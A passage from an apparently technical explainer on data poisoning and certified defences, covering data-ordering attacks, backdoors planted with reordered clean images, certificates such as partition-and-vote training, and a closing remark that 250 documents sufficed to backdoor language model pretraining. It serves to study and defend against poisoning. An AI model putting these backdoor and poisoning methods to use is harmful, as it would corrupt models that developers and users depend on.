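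Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoning data was less effective overall than submitting malicious gradients directly, even when the attacker had the same access. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer pixel values than a typical network has parameters, so most possible gradients can't come from any single image.

### Changing only the order

An attacker may only need to change the order of the training data. Consider a model that predicts $wx$, starts at $w = 0$ and takes one step of size 0.1 on each of the examples $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$, with half the squared error as the loss. If $(1, 1)$ comes first, $w$ moves to 0.1 and then back to 0.06. In the opposite order, $w$ stays at 0 and then moves to 0.1.

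For $N$ batches with gradients $g_j$ and Hessians $H_j$ at the starting point $w_1$, the general formula is

$$w_{N+1} \approx w_1 - \eta\sum_j g_j + \eta^2\sum_j\sum_{k<j} H_j\,g_k.$$

The order of the batches affects the double sum but not the first sum, because the double sum pairs each batch only with the batches before it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) exploited this dependence in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Their attacker trains a surrogate alongside the victim's model, ranks the examples by the surrogate's loss, and feeds them to the victim's model in a harmful order, for instance from lowest loss to highest. A single epoch of this could slow learning or erase the progress so far.

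An attacker can also plant a backdoor using unaltered images. The attacker picks ordinary training images whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch, so the choice of images matters as well as their order. In a CIFAR-10 network, the trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the victim's model and 68% when they couldn't, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted with altered images.

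Someone who only contributes examples cannot carry out this attack, because it requires control of the software or storage that delivers data during training. If the loss is strongly convex, later epochs in random order would also bring the model back towards the same optimum, but a neural network has no unique optimum to return to.

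## Does a failed search mean that a learner is safe?

A failed search doesn't mean that a learner is safe, because the search may have missed an edit that works. Let $D(z)$ be the damage that an edit $z$ does, such as the trained model's error on clean data, and let $D^*$ be the most damage that any edit within the budget can do. If an attacker finds an edit $\hat z$, and someone proves that no allowed edit does more damage than $U$, then

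$$D(\hat z) \;\le\; D^* \;\le\; U.$$

A working attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. A failed search gives no upper bound and only a trivial lower bound, because the attack it found does almost no damage. In the one-parameter learner with a hundred clean examples, one gradient search stopped at an error of 0.04 when the worst case was 1.46.

### How a search misses a working attack

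Searches on real data may also get stuck in local optima. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) ran gradient descent on poisons for a linear SVM and found that it did much less damage than their own attack. They suspected it had stopped in local optima.

A poor hypergradient can have the same effect. Liao and colleagues more than doubled one attack's damage to a fully connected network by changing only the linear solver. Even the exact derivative can mislead the search when training isn't smooth.

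A search may also fail because the attacker used the wrong surrogate. Poisons computed on ResNet-18 rarely worked against VGG11, but that is only weak evidence that VGG11 is hard to poison. Or the search may stop too early, since MetaPoison's success rate kept rising long after its loss had stopped falling.

All these failures make a learner look more robust than it is. A better search can only raise the lower bound.

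### A bound that comes with an attack

Steinhardt and colleagues computed both bounds with one algorithm. Their victim discards training points outside an allowed region $A$ and trains a convex model on the rest. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisons to $n$ clean examples. For any fixed model $w$, the attacker can raise the training loss most by placing every poison at the allowed point with the highest loss, which gives

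$$U(w) = \frac1n L_C(w) + \epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in A}\ell(w;x,y),$$

where $L_C$ is the total loss on the clean data. Training picks the model with the lowest loss, so the result can't exceed $U(w)$ for any $w$. Losses are never negative, so $U(w)$ also limits the loss on the clean data alone.

The algorithm repeatedly finds the allowed point with the highest loss, adds it to a list and adjusts $w$ to lower $U(w)$. The lowest $U(w)$ it finds is the certificate, and the list of points is a candidate attack. If the loss is convex and there are many poisons, the training loss that the attack causes approaches the certificate.

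A small regression shows what the bound measures. The clean points are $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$, and the attacker can add one point at $x=1$ with a label between $-5$ and $5$. With half the squared error as the loss, the total loss is at most $3(w-1)^2 + \frac12(|w|+5)^2$. The clean slope of 1 gives a bound of 18, and a slope of $1/7$ gives the lowest bound, 15.43. Training with a poison labeled $-5$ produces that same slope and total loss, so this bound cannot be tightened. But the clean points contribute only 2.20 of the total, and the rest is the loss on the poison. The certificate is informative about the clean loss only when the model fits the poisons well.

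It also assumes that training loss is close to test loss and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. It fails altogether for neural networks, because poisons might steer training into a bad local minimum.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested SVMs on two image tasks, with a filter that used the true centre of each class. With poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified upper bound on the error was 7% for telling 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either task. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poisons raised the error from 12% to 23%, and the upper bound on the loss was well above the loss that the attack achieved. Koh and colleagues later raised the error to 29% with the same share of poisons, though against a different filter.

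A real victim has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, which lets the attacker move the centres. With 30% poisons, the attack raised the error on digits to 40%. The digit classifier remained certifiably resilient only up to about 5% poisons.

### Partition and vote

Changing how the victim trains can make a certificate much easier to prove. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on its contents, so adding or removing an example changes one part and at most one vote.

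Suppose 50 models classify an image, and 35 vote "dog" and 15 vote "cat". Each changed vote takes one from "dog" and can add one to "cat". After nine changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so "dog" still wins. After ten, it can be 25 to 25, and the tie rule determines the answer. So changing nine examples cannot change the answer, whatever the tie rule, provided that each example stays in its part.

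If a hash function assigns examples to parts, altering an example may move it to another part, which amounts to removing one example and adding another. One alteration can then change two votes, so the 35 to 15 majority is certain to survive only four alterations. If the attacker can flip labels but not alter images, the victim can assign examples to parts by image alone, and the majority is again certain to survive nine.

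The proof holds for any model, including a deep network, as long as its training is deterministic. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the proof covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisons.

In the next table, the certified budget is the number of examples an attacker can add or remove while the vote stays provably correct for half of the test images. The attacker may choose a different edit for each image.

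| Data | Models | Certified budget | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |

More models allow a larger majority, but each one trains on less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models lowered the accuracy and the certified budget. Label flips are easier to withstand because all the models can share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flips, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%.

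*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote training comes within a constant factor of the limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

The models can also train on random samples instead of fixed parts. Suppose each model trains on 1,000 examples drawn with replacement from 50,000, and the attacker alters 11 of the 50,000. A sample contains none of the 11 with probability $(1 - 11/50{,}000)^{1000}$, or 80.2%. The attacker can therefore change at most 19.8% of the votes, which is too few to overturn a 70% to 30% majority. The victim must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models, so this guarantee holds only with high probability.

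*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random samples with noise on the inputs and labels. Its certificates can simultaneously limit the number of altered examples, the change to each input and label, and the change to the test input, which accounts for a backdoor trigger.

### Looking inside the voters

Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one changed example can change a model's vote. If every "dog" model in the 35 to 15 vote needed three label flips to change its answer, the majority would survive 29 flips instead of nine.

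Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model needs and then find the cheapest way to overturn the vote. They use very wide neural networks, which behave like simpler models called kernel methods. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, the prediction for a test image $t$ is the sign of

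$$\sum_i y_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where each label $y_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and $Q_{ti}$ measures how similar the network considers training image $i$ to $t$. The cheapest attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the sign changes. For this learner a failed search does prove safety, because no other set of flips could succeed with fewer.

With one version of the method on CIFAR-10, 10 models withstood a median of 219 flips and 1,000 models withstood 173, so a vote doesn't always need many models. Levine and Feizi's earlier result, 392 flips with a different kind of model, is still higher. A single network trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

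The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks. It also assumes that the attacker flips labels but does not change the images.

### Certificates for ordinary training

A victim who doesn't want to replace one good model with a vote among weaker ones can certify ordinary SGD instead. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this with Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each step, the method bounds the gradients that any allowed poisons could produce at any parameters within those limits, then widens the limits to include every possible update. If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the victim also has to clip the gradients.

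These limits can quickly become too wide to be useful. In the three-point regression, the attacker can choose any label $y$ from $-2$ to $1$, and full training returns a slope between 0.5 and 1. With a starting slope of zero and a step size of 0.1, the method's limits are 0.3 apart after one step, 0.78 apart after two and more than 54 apart after ten. The limits widen this fast because the calculation combines the lowest slope with the gradient at the highest slope, although the two can't occur together in a single training run.

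In a network, the method also lets the attacker pick different poisons for each parameter. It therefore works best with large batches, few epochs and two-class problems. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the last part of a small network on retinal scans, in batches of 6,000. With about 600 labels flipped per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning, so the certificate no longer showed any benefit from the new data. On MNIST, the method never certified more than partition-and-vote training.

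*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by writing the edit, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. As the solver runs, it finds real attacks and proves bounds that certify how much damage any allowed edit could do. When the damage from the strongest attack found equals the tightest bound, that value is the exact worst case.

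The experiments used only linear models. With 100 training points and a one-hour limit, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five label flips. For six or more, it still gave a valid bound but couldn't prove that its best attack was optimal. Earlier interval-based methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy on the same problems. Both the 2024 and 2026 certificates apply to one random seed and one order of the data.

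### Training on poisons

Defences without a certificate can only earn trust by surviving attacks, so it matters whether the attacker knew about the defence. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to poisoning. For each batch, the strongest version of their defence works as follows:

1. Assign about three-quarters of the images to be practice poisons and the rest to be practice targets.
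2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the practice poisons with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the targets toward the wrong label.
4. Train on all the images with their original labels.

The attacker adapted by training the surrogate with the same defence and settings. The table shows success rates when the victim used gradient matching for its practice poisons.

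| Attack | What the victim trained | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 8.3% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 0% |

The defence worked against attacks that were not used in training, which suggests that it does more than block one search method. But the 0% attack success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The attacker's search may also have been weak. When Geiping and colleagues ran the defence inside the poison search, the attack became less effective because the extra changes made the search harder, but a different adaptation might work better.

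The defence reduces accuracy somewhat and requires much more computation. When the victim trained only the last layer, training against Bullseye Polytope reduced that attack's success from 100% to 10%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.97% to 88.64%, and training took 40 minutes instead of 8. Two outlier filters stopped the same attack completely with smaller drawbacks, but the researchers had configured them with the exact number of poisons.

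The defender's own search can also fail. With no defence, a backdoor triggered by a small logo succeeded 80% of the time. Six hours of training on patches optimised for the worst case left that rate at 80%, while 17 minutes of training on patches cut from other training images reduced it to 26%.

### Regularisation tuned on trusted data

Regularisation limits how far a few poisoned examples can move the parameters, but a stronger fixed penalty can also make an attack more damaging. This often happened with Koh and colleagues' attacks, which took the victim's training procedure into account. A victim with some trusted examples can instead choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on those examples.

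In the one-parameter learner, the worst-case poison changed the slope from 1 to $-0.21$ and raised the error to 1.46. A penalty on $w^2$ moves the slope back toward zero, where the error is 1. The victim would see the trusted error fall and choose a strong penalty. Even an attacker who knows about the tuning can't raise the error past about 1, because a strong enough penalty always brings the slope close to zero. The protection is modest, though, since a learner with a slope of zero ignores the input.

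Tuning does nothing against a backdoor if the trusted examples lack the trigger. When the one-parameter learner had a second input for the trigger, one poison set the trigger's weight $v$ to $-11$ and left $w$ at 1, so the output for $x=1$ with the trigger was $-10$. Adding a penalty of $10(w^2+v^2)$ to the summed squared error would change that output to $-0.16$, because only one example contains the trigger, while a hundred keep $w$ near 1. But the penalty also lowers $w$ to 0.82, and the trusted error measures only this side effect. A victim who minimises the trusted error will therefore choose no penalty and keep the backdoor, even if the attacker does not adapt.

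### How wide is the gap?

For CIFAR-10, the gap between certificates and attacks is large. The certified nine additions or removals are 0.018% of the training set and equal only four altered images. Gradient matching altered 500 images, 125 times as many, to reach its 90% success rate.

However, the two figures describe different learners. The certificate applies to a vote among 50 models with 70% accuracy, while the attack succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-18. Ordinary networks can fail with far fewer than 500 poisons. MetaPoison sometimes needed only five, and occasionally one, so no certificate for such a network could protect every test image against five altered training images.

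The uncertainty about the vote itself is even wider. In the 35 to 15 example, an attacker who rewrites 11 whole parts of about 1,000 images each can certainly change the answer. If altered images stay in their parts, the smallest successful edit is between 10 and 11,000 images. A search aimed at the vote could lower the upper figure, and closer analysis of the individual models could raise the lower one.

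The gap is much smaller for some simpler problems. Levine and Feizi's classifier for telling 1s from 7s was 95.5% accurate, and they certified every correctly classified test image against 5,952 label flips among 13,007 training examples. Flipping half the labels, about 6,504, could remove all the information in them, so no method could certify against many more flips. When the filter knew the true class centres, the worst error Steinhardt and colleagues found for the SVM on the same digits was 4%, and their certificate allowed 7%.

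None of these certificates covers language model pretraining, where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Partition-and-vote training would require pretraining many separate models, each on a fraction of the text.
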